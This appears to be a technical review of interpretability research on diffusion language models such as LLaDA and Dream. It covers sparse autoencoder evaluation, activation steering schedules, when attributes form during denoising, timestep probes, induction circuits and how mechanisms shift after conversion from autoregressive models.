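Wang and colleagues' measure of explained variance has a similar weakness, at least for LLaDA. They divide the squared error by the activation's total squared length, without first subtracting the average activation. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that one entry of LLaDA's activations stays very large and nearly constant at every position through the first half of the network. Suppose that entry is always 50 and the others together add 100 to the squared length. An SAE that reproduced only that entry would score 2,500 / 2,600, or 96%.

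LLaDA does depend on that entry. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it, accuracy on a small set of school maths problems fell from 83% to zero, and the model answered a question about buying glasses by repeating "buy". Removing the largest entry in Llama 3.1 lowered accuracy by only four points. An SAE for LLaDA therefore has to reconstruct this entry accurately, but doing so is little evidence about the other features.

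### Why would an autoencoder lower the loss?

A better test of an SAE is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how the model's prediction loss changes. In autoregressive models, the loss usually rises because the reconstruction omits some information. Wang and colleagues found that in early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the loss could fall instead, especially when the SAE used few features at a time. They don't explain this effect.

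One possible explanation is that the early layers of diffusion models contain a lot of redundant detail. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA's activations hardly change direction from one layer to the next over roughly the first 13 layers. The single huge entry accounts for much of this similarity, but it doesn't account for their second test, in which LLaDA kept 94% of its score on the same kind of maths problems when they skipped six of its 32 layers. Qwen kept only 42% when they skipped four of its 28.

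Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because Dream shows the effect too. Goel and colleagues found that Dream's layers still resemble Qwen's and lack LLaDA's redundancy, as did Conzelmann and colleagues. Redundancy also wouldn't explain why the replacement helps, only why it does no harm.

Another possibility is that the reconstruction makes the model less overconfident. The loss on a blank is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the right word, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.9 at nine blanks and 0.001 at a tenth. The average loss is 0.79. If the reconstruction loses some detail and changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.02, the average loss falls to 0.59, although the model is less sure of nine correct answers and still gets the tenth wrong. Confident mistakes may be more common in the diffusion test,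 where the model often has to guess from a text that is mostly blank. Counting correctly filled blanks would show whether the SAE makes more predictions correct or only makes the model less overconfident.

A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a fall in the loss, whatever its cause, means that the SAE has altered the computation, not that it is unusually accurate.

### Steering at every position or only at the blanks

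Steering a diffusion language model also requires deciding whether to keep editing the activations at words the sampler has already fixed, a choice that doesn't arise with autoregressive models. These edits can't change the fixed words, but they can change the information the model uses to fill the remaining blanks.

The choice of which positions to steer also affects how many edits the model receives. Wang and colleagues generated 30 tokens in 30 steps. If the sampler fills one blank per step, steering every new position at every step makes 30 × 30 = 900 edits, and steering only the remaining blanks makes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465. An autoregressive model would receive 30 edits for the same number of tokens.

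They steered every position in Dream but only the blanks in LLaDA, so their main results can't show which approach is better. In a few examples from Dream, they varied the number of positions steered at each step. When they used a feature for audio equipment on text that opened with "Once upon a time", steering five positions produced a sentence about adjusting the audio, while steering 15 produced one full of references to channels, speakers and surround sound.

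### Is steering two to ten times better?

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering scores in deep layers are typically 2 to 10 times as high in diffusion models as in autoregressive ones. For each feature, they continued five neutral openings with and without steering and calculated

S = C + 0.3 · P

C is the increase in a score for how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept. P is the fraction by which perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and serves here as a rough measure of fluency. If C is 0.33 and steering lowers perplexity by 18%, S is 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.18, or 0.38. The table gives C and then S for Qwen and Dream.

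| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE trained on blanks | Dream, SAE trained on visible words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.38 |

Up to layer 14, steering adds about as much of the concept to Qwen's text as to Dream's. Dream scores higher in the first three rows mostly because steering raised its perplexity less than Qwen's. At layer 23, Dream's score is 1.6 times Qwen's with one SAE and about equal to Qwen's with the other. At layer 27, Dream scores clearly higher, but the ratio isn't meaningful because Qwen's score is slightly negative.

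LLaDA's advantage over LLaMA also depends heavily on the perplexity part of the score. At layer 26, LLaDA's best score is five times LLaMA's (0.20 compared with 0.04), but its concept gain is only about 1.5 times as large (0.25 compared with 0.17). At layer 1, LLaMA has a concept gain of 0.08 but a score of −2.29, so steering made the perplexity of its text about nine times as high. This part of the score isn't a reliable guide to quality, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

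The number of edits also differs, but 900 edits are not 30 times as strong as 30, because an edit is lost wherever the sampler blanks the word again. In one set of examples with a feature for upper and lower bounds, Dream mentioned bounds most often with 10 denoising steps and least often with 50, even though more steps meant more edits. These are single examples, but they count against the idea that repetition alone strengthens steering.

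Wang and colleagues say they tried the same range of strengths on all the models, but their appendix lists a strength of 2 for Qwen and up to 3 for Dream. Qwen's very small gain at layer 27 might only mean that the edit was too weak there. The SAEs also have different features in each model, so the scores come from steering different concepts. An SAE with more features for particular words would probably be easier to steer with than one with more abstract features.

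The autoregressive baseline could also be stronger. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labels SAE features using datasets of labelled texts instead of a language model's descriptions, and steers much better than an influential earlier test reported. Its steering still does not quite match prompting, and *DLM-Scope* does not include that comparison. The evidence suggests that SAE steering works about as well in Dream as in Qwen through most of the network, and may work better near the end.

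### Features that keep changing after a word is written

In an autoregressive model, the activations at a word don't change once the model has processed it, because they don't depend on later words. In a masked diffusion model, the word stays the same, but its activations change as the model fills in the blanks around it. Wang and colleagues used SAEs to track these changes when Dream filled in the blanks in different orders.

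Dream answered 800 school maths problems, using 128 denoising steps per problem and filling in one token per step. It got 8% right when it filled the blanks in random order, 59% when it filled the lowest-entropy blanks first, and 56% when it prioritised blanks with the largest probability gap between the two most likely tokens.

At each position, they measured how similar the strongest features were in consecutive steps by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either step. If the features are {1, 2, 3, 4} in one step and {2, 3, 4, 5} in the next, the similarity is 3 / 5, or 0.6. When the sampler filled in the blanks in random order, the features changed little throughout. With the two better orders, the features at blanks changed more at first and then settled, but features in deep layers kept changing even after the sampler had filled in the word.

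Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help in designing better decoding orders. But they compared only three orders, so almost any difference between the random order and the other two would correlate with accuracy. A useful signal would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the same order. The changes are also modest, since the strongest feature at a position mostly stayed the same under all three orders.

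Reading a word's features once isn't enough to monitor a diffusion model, because the word's meaning may change as the model fills in the rest of the sentence.

### Reusing an SAE after instruction tuning

Companies usually train a base model on general text and then tune it to follow instructions. Training new SAEs after every round of tuning would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Dream into its instruction-tuned version. From layer 1 to layer 23, these SAEs affected the loss almost exactly as much as SAEs trained on the tuned model did. At layer 27, the base model's SAE raised the loss much more, especially when the model was answering instructions.

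Layer 27 is also where steering scored best, so the most useful SAE for steering is the one that needs retraining. The test measures only how well the old features reconstruct the new activations, not whether steering with them still has the same effect.

### Steering toward a reference text

Steering doesn't require an SAE. Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, steer with a reference text, such as a glowing review when they want positive text. Their method adapts an image-editing technique that copies the coarse structure of a reference picture and lets the model fill in the detail. At each denoising step, it does the following:

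1. Blank out as much of the reference text as is still blank in the new text.
2. Run both texts through the model.
3. At one or two chosen layers, average each text's activations over a window of neighbouring positions.
4. Shift the new text's activations by a multiple of the difference:

new h = h + α · (average of reference − average of h)

Suppose one entry of the activations is 1, 4 and 1 at three neighbouring positions in the new text, and 7, 5 and 6 in the reference. The averages are 2 and 6. With α = 1, the middle value becomes 4 + (6 − 2) = 8, which is still 2 above the local average, now equal to the reference's. This is meant to transfer what neighbouring words have in common, such as a positive tone, without copying the words themselves.

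In LLaDA, 100% of the steered 50-token continuations were positive, compared with 69% for the best of three methods that generate several candidates and favour the promising ones. In MDLM, a much smaller model, the figures were 65% and 37%. Avrahami and Nachmani took the competing results from another paper, and those methods used twice as much computation as their own. With just 20 harmless reference texts, they also reduced the share of toxic continuations LLaDA produced for 791 highly toxic prompts from 41% to 8%. Generating four candidates and keeping the best reduced it to 13%.

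A test with deliberately damaged references shows what the method transfers. Intact references gave positive text 97% of the time. Shuffling them in chunks of ten words lowered this only to 96%, and shuffling every word still gave 61%, compared with 37% for grammatical nonsense. Individual words therefore seem to account for a good part of the effect. Fully shuffled references also made the output less fluent, lowering GPT-4o's fluency rating from 4.2 to 2.2 out of 5.

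Middle and late layers worked best, which agrees with the *DLM-Scope* results. But this method reveals less about the model than an SAE does, because it copies whatever the reference contains without identifying a direction for "positive". A positive, formal reference might well make the text formal too.

### Moving whole distributions

*An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* applies activation transport to LLaDA and Dream. Like the earlier method, it matches both the average and the spread of the target activations, here with a map of the form

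T(x) = W x + b

Ordinary steering is the special case where W leaves x unchanged and b is the steering vector. Removing a direction u is another, with W x = x − (x · u) u and b = 0.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that adding the difference between averages, the usual method, is the best map only if both sets of activations form single clusters of the same shape. Suppose the source activations lie around −5 and 5, and the target activations around −1 and 1. Both averages are zero, so adding their difference would do nothing, while multiplying by 0.2 moves both groups to the right place. Even this kind of map can fail when there are several irregular clusters.

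On two versions of LLaDA and one of Dream, the transport method improved instruction-following accuracy by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Following instructions is a harder test than making text positive, which a few cheerful words can be enough to pass.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that refusal in several masked models depends on a low-dimensional direction, but that this direction does not reliably carry over to an autoregressive model.

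### When a bias on words works better

An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, compared activation steering with two simpler methods: asking for the desired style in the prompt, and their own method, which changes the model's output instead of its activations. They count how often each token appears in, say, polite and impolite texts, turn the counts into a score for each token, and add a multiple of that score to the model's output at every blank.

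If a polite word has a score of 4 and the multiplier is 0.5, the method adds 2 to the word's output score. This multiplies the word's odds by e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 0.2 rises to about 0.65. The table shows how often GPT-5 mini judged that the text had the requested reading level or degree of politeness. Each test had three levels, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and task | Prompt | Activation steering | Bias on words |
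|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, reading level | 34.9% | 40.5% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA, politeness | 63.2% | 31.0% | 64.0% |
| Dream, reading level | 30.5% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| Dream, politeness | 52.6% | 42.5% | 60.5% |

Activation steering did worse than the prompt in three of the four cases and was often no better than guessing. It also raised perplexity on the reading-level task, from 40 to 90 in LLaDA and from 92 to 150 in Dream. An and Han had adapted it from work on refusal and had more reason to tune their own method than this one, so a better version might do well here. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained SAEs on four diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream. They found SAE steering more consistent than prompts or other activation edits, although steering with equal strength at every step harmed the text.

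The success of the word bias may help explain why Dream responded so well to steering at layer 27. Dream has 28 layers, so layer 27 is the last if the numbering starts at 0. A vector added there passes only through a final normalisation and the output layer, so it acts much like a fixed bias on the vocabulary. Such a bias can only change which word comes next in an autoregressive model, but in a diffusion model, as An and Han point out, it also changes which blanks the sampler fills first, because the sampler favours confident predictions. The boosted words go in early, and the rest of the sentence has to fit around them.

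## When does a diffusion language model settle what it will say?

Diffusion language models settle different properties of a text at different times, and the timing varies by model. In MDLM, the features for a text's topic are half formed after 2% of the denoising steps, and those for its sentiment after 23%. In Dream, both form in the last quarter of the steps. Steering mostly while a property is forming usually damages the text less than steering at every step. When a property counts as settled also depends on whether we measure features or words, because a feature can become active long before the words stop changing.

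### Measuring when an attribute forms

Zhou and colleagues compared MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA and Dream. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and 124 million parameters each, but were trained with different losses. The attributes they studied were topic (sports or business), sentiment (positive or negative) and style (formal or informal).

For each attribute, they looked for SAE features that were more active on one kind of text than on the other, using texts with 30%, 50% or 70% of the words masked. They kept the 20 features that separated the two kinds best, and then measured when these features became active:

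1. Generate 5,000 texts and record the features at every denoising step.
2. Keep the texts that a classifier confidently assigns to the target, such as sports.
3. Average the activations over these texts at each step.
4. Divide the run into equal blocks, usually eight, and calculate how much the average rises in each, counting a fall as zero.
5. Divide each block's rise by the total.

Suppose there are four blocks, and the average activation starts at 0 and is 6, 9, 8 and 10 after each successive block. Counting the fall from 9 to 8 as 0, the rises are 6, 3, 0 and 2, so the first block accounts for 6/11 of the total rise, or about 55%.

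In the deepest layer studied, MDLM completed half of its rise for topic by step 22 of 1,024 and half of its rise for sentiment by step 232. The first eighth of the run contained 71% of the rise for topic in MDLM and 75% in SEDD. LLaDA had a different order, with 72% of the rise for sentiment in the first eighth but only 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, nothing rose at any layer during the first three quarters of the run. These four text models have no common order, whereas Stable Diffusion seems to settle layout before style.

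Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream forms attributes late because it started from the weights of an autoregressive model. That may be right, but the comparison with LLaDA doesn't isolate this cause, because Dream also ran for 256 steps, compared with LLaDA's 64, and used a different rule for choosing which blanks to fill.

The early rise for topic in MDLM comes before the model has settled most of the words. Using the logit lens, Zhou and colleagues found that the last layer's predictions matched the finished text at 3.6% of positions at the first step and 60% halfway through. Early in the run, the topic features were also more active at blanks than at visible words, so the network seems to represent the subject of words it hasn't yet chosen.

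This doesn't prove that the topic is fixed by step 22, because the second step of the procedure keeps only texts that turned out to be about sports. The procedure therefore can't measure how often a text with active sports features ends up about something else. One could measure that by saving the partly filled text at step 22, finishing it many times with different random choices, and counting how often the topic changes.

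### Concentrating the steering

Zhou and colleagues use these measurements to decide how strongly to steer at each step:

strength = α · (this block's share of the rise) / (largest share of any block)

In the four-block example, the strengths are α, 0.5α, 0 and 0.33α. Uniform steering would use α throughout.

To see why this might help, let s_t be the change in the attribute per unit of steering at step t, and let c_t measure how much steering at that step disturbs the model's predictions. For small edits with strengths α_t, the totals are

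change = Σ s_t α_t,  cost = ½ Σ c_t α_t²

The KL divergence measures how far the steered predictions are from the original ones. It grows with the square of the steering strength because it has its minimum, zero, when there is no edit.

Slightly raising the strength α_t at one step increases the change in proportion to s_t and the penalty in proportion to c_t α_t. If one step gave more change per unit of penalty than another, moving some strength to it would improve the schedule. The ratio s_t / (c_t α_t) is therefore the same at every step of the best schedule, so α_t is proportional to s_t / c_t.

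Take two steps with sensitivities of 3 and 1 and costs of 1 each. Uniform steering with a strength of 1 gives a change of 3 + 1 = 4 at a cost of ½ · (1 + 1) = 1. The best schedule has strengths in the ratio 3 to 1, and for the same cost of 1 these are 1.342 and 0.447. The change is then 3 · 1.342 + 0.447 = 4.47, or 1.118 times as much. The square of this gain is 1.25, which agrees with the general formula:

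gain² = (Σ s_t² / c_t) · (Σ c_t) / (Σ s_t)² = 10 · 2 / 16 = 1.25

The best schedule achieves the original change of 4 with a penalty of 0.8 instead of 1. The squared gain would be 2 if the sensitivities were 4 and 0, but only 1, which is no benefit, if they were equal.

Nobody can observe s_t and c_t directly, so Zhou and colleagues use the rise in the features as a substitute for s_t / c_t. This works if a model is easiest to steer while the features are rising. But sports features may also rise because words about sports have already appeared, in which case the best time to steer has probably passed.

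### What adaptive steering gains and loses

For each method, Zhou and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 20 and chose the one that gave the most control while staying within a limit on perplexity or, for LLaDA, on fluency. The table gives averages for steering one attribute at a time. In each cell, the first number is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the attribute, the second is perplexity (lower is usually better) and the third is a fluency rating from 1 to 5 by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

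| Model | No steering | Uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% / 46.0 / 2.32 | 89.5% / 86.3 / 2.06 | 89.1% / 59.7 / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4% / 48.1 / 2.23 | 97.7% / 83.8 / 2.00 | 89.1% / 48.9 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1% / 7.1 / 3.56 | 95.0% / 35.2 / 2.56 | 84.8% / 5.5 / 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8% / 8.6 / 3.75 | 99.5% / 35.8 / 2.05 | 98.8% / 20.8 / 2.21 |

The adaptive schedule's advantage is clearest on MDLM, where it keeps almost the same control at a much lower perplexity. On SEDD and LLaDA, it produces better text but loses 9 to 10 points of control, so these results alone don't show that it achieves a better trade-off. On Dream, control is equal and perplexity is lower, but the text is poor with or without the adaptive schedule. For sports, adaptive steering reached 100% confidence with a fluency score of 1.19, on a scale where the judge's instructions define 1 as incoherent gibberish.

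The adaptive schedule gave significantly better quality than the next-best SAE schedule in 22 of 28 combinations of model and attribute. Four of the six exceptions were on Dream. The two schedules were about equal for style, and the adaptive one was worse in all three cases that combined topic with other attributes. For example, steering both sentiment and topic gave a perplexity of 48.5 with the adaptive schedule and 21.8 with the uniform one. A schedule that puts all the steering in the last quarter leaves little time to separate the attributes.

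Zhou and colleagues also report that adaptive steering gives equal or better quality in 97.5% of comparisons at the same α. This is almost bound to happen, because the adaptive schedule is never stronger than the uniform one and is usually weaker. In a fairer comparison, at equal control, adaptive steering had better quality in 82% of cases. It also did better in 72% of comparisons with a constant strength applied only during the blocks where most of the rise happens, so the shape of the schedule seems to matter as well as the choice of steps. At equal quality, however, it had more control than uniform steering in only 47% of cases. Some of these may be near-ties, since both methods often reach almost 100% control.

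Adaptive steering also disturbs untargeted attributes less. On MDLM, uniform steering shifted them by up to 57 percentage points, compared with 33 for the adaptive schedule.

The formula predicts that attributes with a more concentrated rise should gain more, and the three attributes followed the predicted order in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA. But Zhou and colleagues compared them at equal α, where a more concentrated schedule also steers less in total, so quality would improve even if the timing were wrong. The result also depends on using perplexity for MDLM and SEDD but fluency for LLaDA. When fluency is used for all three models, only LLaDA has the predicted order. A stronger test would keep the shape of the schedule but move it to the wrong part of the run.

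### Why repetition lowers perplexity

LLaDA needs a measure other than perplexity because strong steering makes it repeat itself, and repeated words are easy to predict. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a separate language model gives to the words, and lower is better. Suppose a text consists of "match" ten times, with a probability of 1% for the first and 90% for each of the others. Its perplexity is about 1.7. An ordinary ten-word sentence with a probability of 15% for each word has a perplexity of 6.7, so the useless text scores better.

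When Zhou and colleagues steered LLaDA toward informal text at a constant strength during the most active blocks, perplexity fell from 7.1 to 4.0 and fluency fell from 3.56 to 1.94. Across all of LLaDA's settings, higher perplexity went with slightly better fluency (a correlation of 0.21), but in the other three models it went with clearly worse fluency (−0.77 to −0.88). The share of distinct word pairs, which is low in repetitive text, correlated much more strongly with LLaDA's fluency (0.93).

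Uniform steering's perplexity of 35.2 on LLaDA seems to contradict this, but a single text may have inflated it. For style, perplexity averaged 93 with a standard deviation of 1,256, about what one text with a perplexity of 18,000 among 200 ordinary ones would produce.

Perplexity may also be misleading for SEDD. When Zhou and colleagues used the adaptive schedule to steer several attributes at once, SEDD's text had a lower average perplexity than unsteered text (42.5 versus 48.1) but was slightly less fluent.

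### Readable, stable and sensitive

Feature activations are only one way to time a decision. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Harry Lu (2026) separately measured when a probe can read a property from LLaDA's activations, when a prediction stops changing, and when damage to the partly filled text does the most harm. Lu masked 40% of the words in 200 short Wikipedia passages, had LLaDA fill them in over 32 steps, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

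At the first step, probes could already identify a missing word's part of speech 58% of the time, its broad category of meaning 60% of the time and the exact word 13% of the time. These figures rose by only two or three points by the last step. This suggests that the broad properties are easier to read than the exact word at every step, partly because the probe for the exact word had to choose among about 3,400 words, and a third of the test words never appeared in its training data. Harry Lu instead describes the broad properties as recovered earlier than the exact word.

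Predictions then stopped changing after an average of 3.4 steps for numbers, 4.1 for nouns, 4.5 for verbs, and about 5 for punctuation and words like "of".

A stable prediction can still be wrong. In one run, predictions that never changed from the first step were correct 62% of the time, while those that settled between steps 5 and 9 were correct only 31% of the time. The model also became overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, grew from 3 percentage points at the start to 42 at the end, although the model remained somewhat more confident in right answers (88%) than in wrong ones (82%).

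To measure sensitivity, Harry Lu blanked 20% of the positions again at a chosen step and let the model continue. Doing this at the start lowered final accuracy by about one point. Doing it at steps 15 to 18, long after the average prediction had stopped changing, caused the largest drop, about 11 points.

Almost all of the largest drop was at the blanked positions. At step 2, the total drop was only 3.1 points, but 3.0 of these were at other positions. Early damage therefore spreads to the rest of the text, while later damage mostly stays at the blanked positions. This is partly expected, because blanking a position that is still blank has no direct effect. Harry Lu does not call the experiment a full account of cause and effect, because it measures the response to only one kind of damage.

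Early edits may be more useful for steering a whole text because they spread to other words, even if later edits change individual words more reliably. However, these passages had most of their words in place from the start, so the timings could be quite different when LLaDA writes from scratch.

### Activations that track progress

Steering on a schedule requires knowing how far generation has progressed. LLaDA and Dream never receive the timestep as an input, but Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Clocks* that the models' activations contain it. They trained small neural networks as probes that used the activation at a single position to predict what share of the response had been filled in. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variation in that share at every layer, and Dream gave similar results. Predictions were only slightly more accurate from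 activations at blanks than from those at visible words.

Rulli and colleagues then tried to change this signal. They divided progress into 100 levels and averaged the activations over all response positions at each one. To steer from the current level to another, they used

new activation = activation − average at the current level + average at the target level

Steering a late layer toward a later level made the model's predictions more confident, and steering it toward an earlier level made them less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and altered the predictions about half as much. Steering early layers had little more effect than random changes. When the researchers changed layer 6 of LLaDA, the later layers mostly removed the change, and by the end the probes gave nearly the same readings as in an unedited run.

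It is less clear that these edits change an internal estimate of time. The averages include blanks and visible words, and the proportion of each changes as the text fills up. Suppose one entry of the activations is always 2 at blanks and 6 at visible words. Its average is 3 when a quarter of the text is filled in and 5 when three quarters are. Steering from the earlier average to the later one adds 2 at every position, which moves the blanks halfway toward looking like visible words. This could make the predictions more confident even if the activations contain no signal for time.

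Such a mixture would also put the averages on a straight line. Rulli and colleagues found that they lie close to one, with a single direction generally explaining more than 90% of the variation between levels. But the line bends, and probes trained only on blanks also worked, so the mixture can't explain everything. Averaging only over blanks would give a cleaner steering vector.

The probe result needs a different check, because a network can pass on information about progress without having learned to use it. In *Mean Mode Screaming*, Pengqi Lu (2026) trained a 400-layer image transformer that doesn't receive the timestep. A linear probe on the average activation of the image tokens predicted the noise level almost perfectly throughout the network. But a probe could already predict the noise level fairly well from the early layers of an untrained network, which makes sense because the noise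 is visible in the input. Training preserved the signal through the deeper layers and carried it to the text tokens, where it became readable after a few layers.

The same could be true of text. An attention layer that weighted all positions equally would give each one the average over the sequence. If blanks contributed 1 and words contributed 0, a sequence with five blanks in eight positions would give 0.625 at every position, and a probe at any position could read how much of the text was filled in. Running the probes on an untrained copy of LLaDA would show how much of the signal comes from training.

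Rulli and colleagues conclude that tools for reading LLaDA and Dream don't need the timestep as an extra input. This doesn't extend to MDLM, which, unlike those models, receives the noise level and adjusts its output layer to it. When Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to MDLM without this adjustment, at most 8% of the predictions matched the final text, compared with up to 87% when they included it.

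## Do diffusion language models compute the way autoregressive models do?

Diffusion language models share some mechanisms with autoregressive models, and a model's training history affects which ones. Small masked diffusion models learn to copy from repeated text much as autoregressive models do, except that they use the words on both sides of a blank. Dream, which was initialized with an autoregressive model's weights, keeps much of that model's internal structure, although conversion can move the computation for some tasks to very different layers. LLaDA, trained from scratch, has a different structure in its early layers but seems to look up facts in a similar place.

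### Copying from repeated text

Given the sequence A B C A B, an autoregressive model can predict C because C followed B last time. This is called induction, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the circuit behind it, which uses two kinds of attention head:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The activation at C now records that B came just before.
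2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B attends to positions that record a preceding B, and so finds C.
3. The induction head raises the score for C as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the two positions share no information at first, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Removing the induction heads from small models makes them worse at learning from examples in the prompt.

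A masked model can't do exactly this at a blank, because the induction head's search in step 2 depends on the visible B, and every blank enters the network as the same mask token.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models of the same design, with one to three layers of 16 attention heads and no MLPs. They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, so only the repetition could help predict them. They scored the models by how much the log probability of the right token increased compared with a sequence that doesn't repeat.

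Models with one layer scored close to zero. Diffusion models with two layers scored 4.13 when copying from earlier text, which means that the repetition made the right token about 62 times as likely. They scored 4.07 when copying from later text, which an autoregressive model can't see.

Suppose A B C appears in the text and the model has to complete A _ C. One head in the first layer copies information about each position's left neighbour into that position, and another does the same for the right neighbour. The blank and the visible B then both contain the information that A is on the left and C is on the right. Induction heads in the second layer match this information and copy B into the blank.

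To check this, Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average on sequences without repetition. In six models with total scores of 3.5 to 4.7, removing the main previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 3.3, and removing the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3. Removing a head that attends two positions away lowered it by only 0.4 to 0.7.

The weights are consistent with the ablations. An induction head's attention score is a sum of terms, each pairing something recorded at the blank with something recorded at the visible token. The largest term always came from the same first-layer head at both positions. That term contributed 2.7 to 8.3, and every other term contributed less than 2.4.

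The models can also use the left and right neighbours separately. When one earlier passage matched only the left neighbour and suggested A, and another matched only the right neighbour and suggested B, the models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward B, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward A.

The two-layer diffusion models did better at induction than the autoregressive ones when they could see context on both sides, scoring 4.39 compared with 3.46. With only the nearby left context visible, they scored 2.23. They may do worse from one side because they have to divide the same number of heads between two directions.

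Catruna and Radoi also found that, after the first attention layer, a linear probe at a single position could predict what share of the whole text was blank, explaining 82% to 91% of the variation. This signal would serve no purpose in an autoregressive model. When they copied it from a heavily masked run into the same blank of a lightly masked one, the model became less certain of its prediction. Because this experiment compared a blank with a blank, it is cleaner evidence that a model uses an internal measure of progress than *Subliminal Clocks*, whose steering vectors mixed blanks with visible words.

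Researchers looking for induction heads in a masked model therefore have to change the usual test, which checks where a head attends from a visible, repeated token. It is unclear whether the same circuit exists in large models with MLPs, or whether it explains learning from ordinary text. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of blanks, so it may need a different circuit.

### Comparing a model before and after conversion

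*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two large diffusion models with the autoregressive models that other groups had converted them from. The pairs are Dream and Qwen-2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA and LLaMA-2-7B.

Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates how much each connection between two parts of the network matters for a task. For "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to", the answer is "Mary". The researchers run this prompt and a corrupted version in which the names imply a different answer. In the diffusion models, both versions have the same blanks. The score for each connection, or edge, is

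score = (activation on the clean prompt − activation on the corrupted one) · average gradient

The gradient measures how much the answer's score changes when the activation changes slightly. Averaging it over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one makes the estimate more reliable. If an activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and the average gradient is 0.3, the edge's score is (5 − 2) × 0.3 = 0.9. This takes much less computation than removing a million edges one by one.

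Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model and calculated the overlap by dividing the number of edges found in both models by the number found in either. An overlap of 0.193 means about 324 of each model's 1,000 edges were shared. They also calculated the average layer, weighted by score. For example, if a quarter of the total score is at layer 4 and the rest is at layer 20, the average is 16.

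The table expresses their overlaps as shared edges. In the first two tasks, the preceding text is enough to work out the answer. Countdown requires combining numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8, and infilling requires supplying a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

| Task | Edges shared by Qwen and Dream | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Edges shared by LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA |
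|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the object | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about one, so even 16 is more than expected by chance. Still, Dream solves Countdown with almost entirely different top edges from Qwen's, and much earlier in the network. On the names task, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of edges that weren't shared left it at 92%. On Countdown, removing selected parts of layers 2 to 8 in a diffusion model cut accuracy from 91% to 35%, while removing random or later parts left it at 89%.

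Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves the old mechanism when the preceding text is enough to determine the answer and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The results on Countdown and the names task support this, but those on the other two tasks are less clear. Qwen and Dream share more edges on infilling than on the names task. The infilling result also depends on the number of denoising steps. The table uses three steps for Dream, but in a separate test with two or four steps, Dream's average layer was about 10.6, only three layers earlier than Qwen's and a smaller shift than on the year task.

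Conversion also seems to spread the computation over more components. On the year task, a measure of how strongly individual components promote particular words was 3.1 for Qwen and 0.09 for Dream. If that holds more widely, searching for one decisive head may reveal less in Dream.

### What 1,000 edges can show

Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-ranked edges in every model so that differences in the number of edges wouldn't affect the overlap. They say these edges are neither a complete circuit nor the smallest set that can do the task. If an edge ranked 900th in Qwen and 1,100th in Dream, the comparison would count it as lost even though Dream still used it.

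The shift in depth on Countdown appeared at every cut-off tested, from 50 to 1,000, but the exact overlaps changed. The overlap between Qwen and Dream on the year task ranged from 0.29 to 0.43. The overlap also depended on the choice of corrupted prompt. With a harder corruption of the names task, it was 0.39, twice the figure in the main comparison. These results therefore don't support a claim as precise as "a third of the circuit survives."

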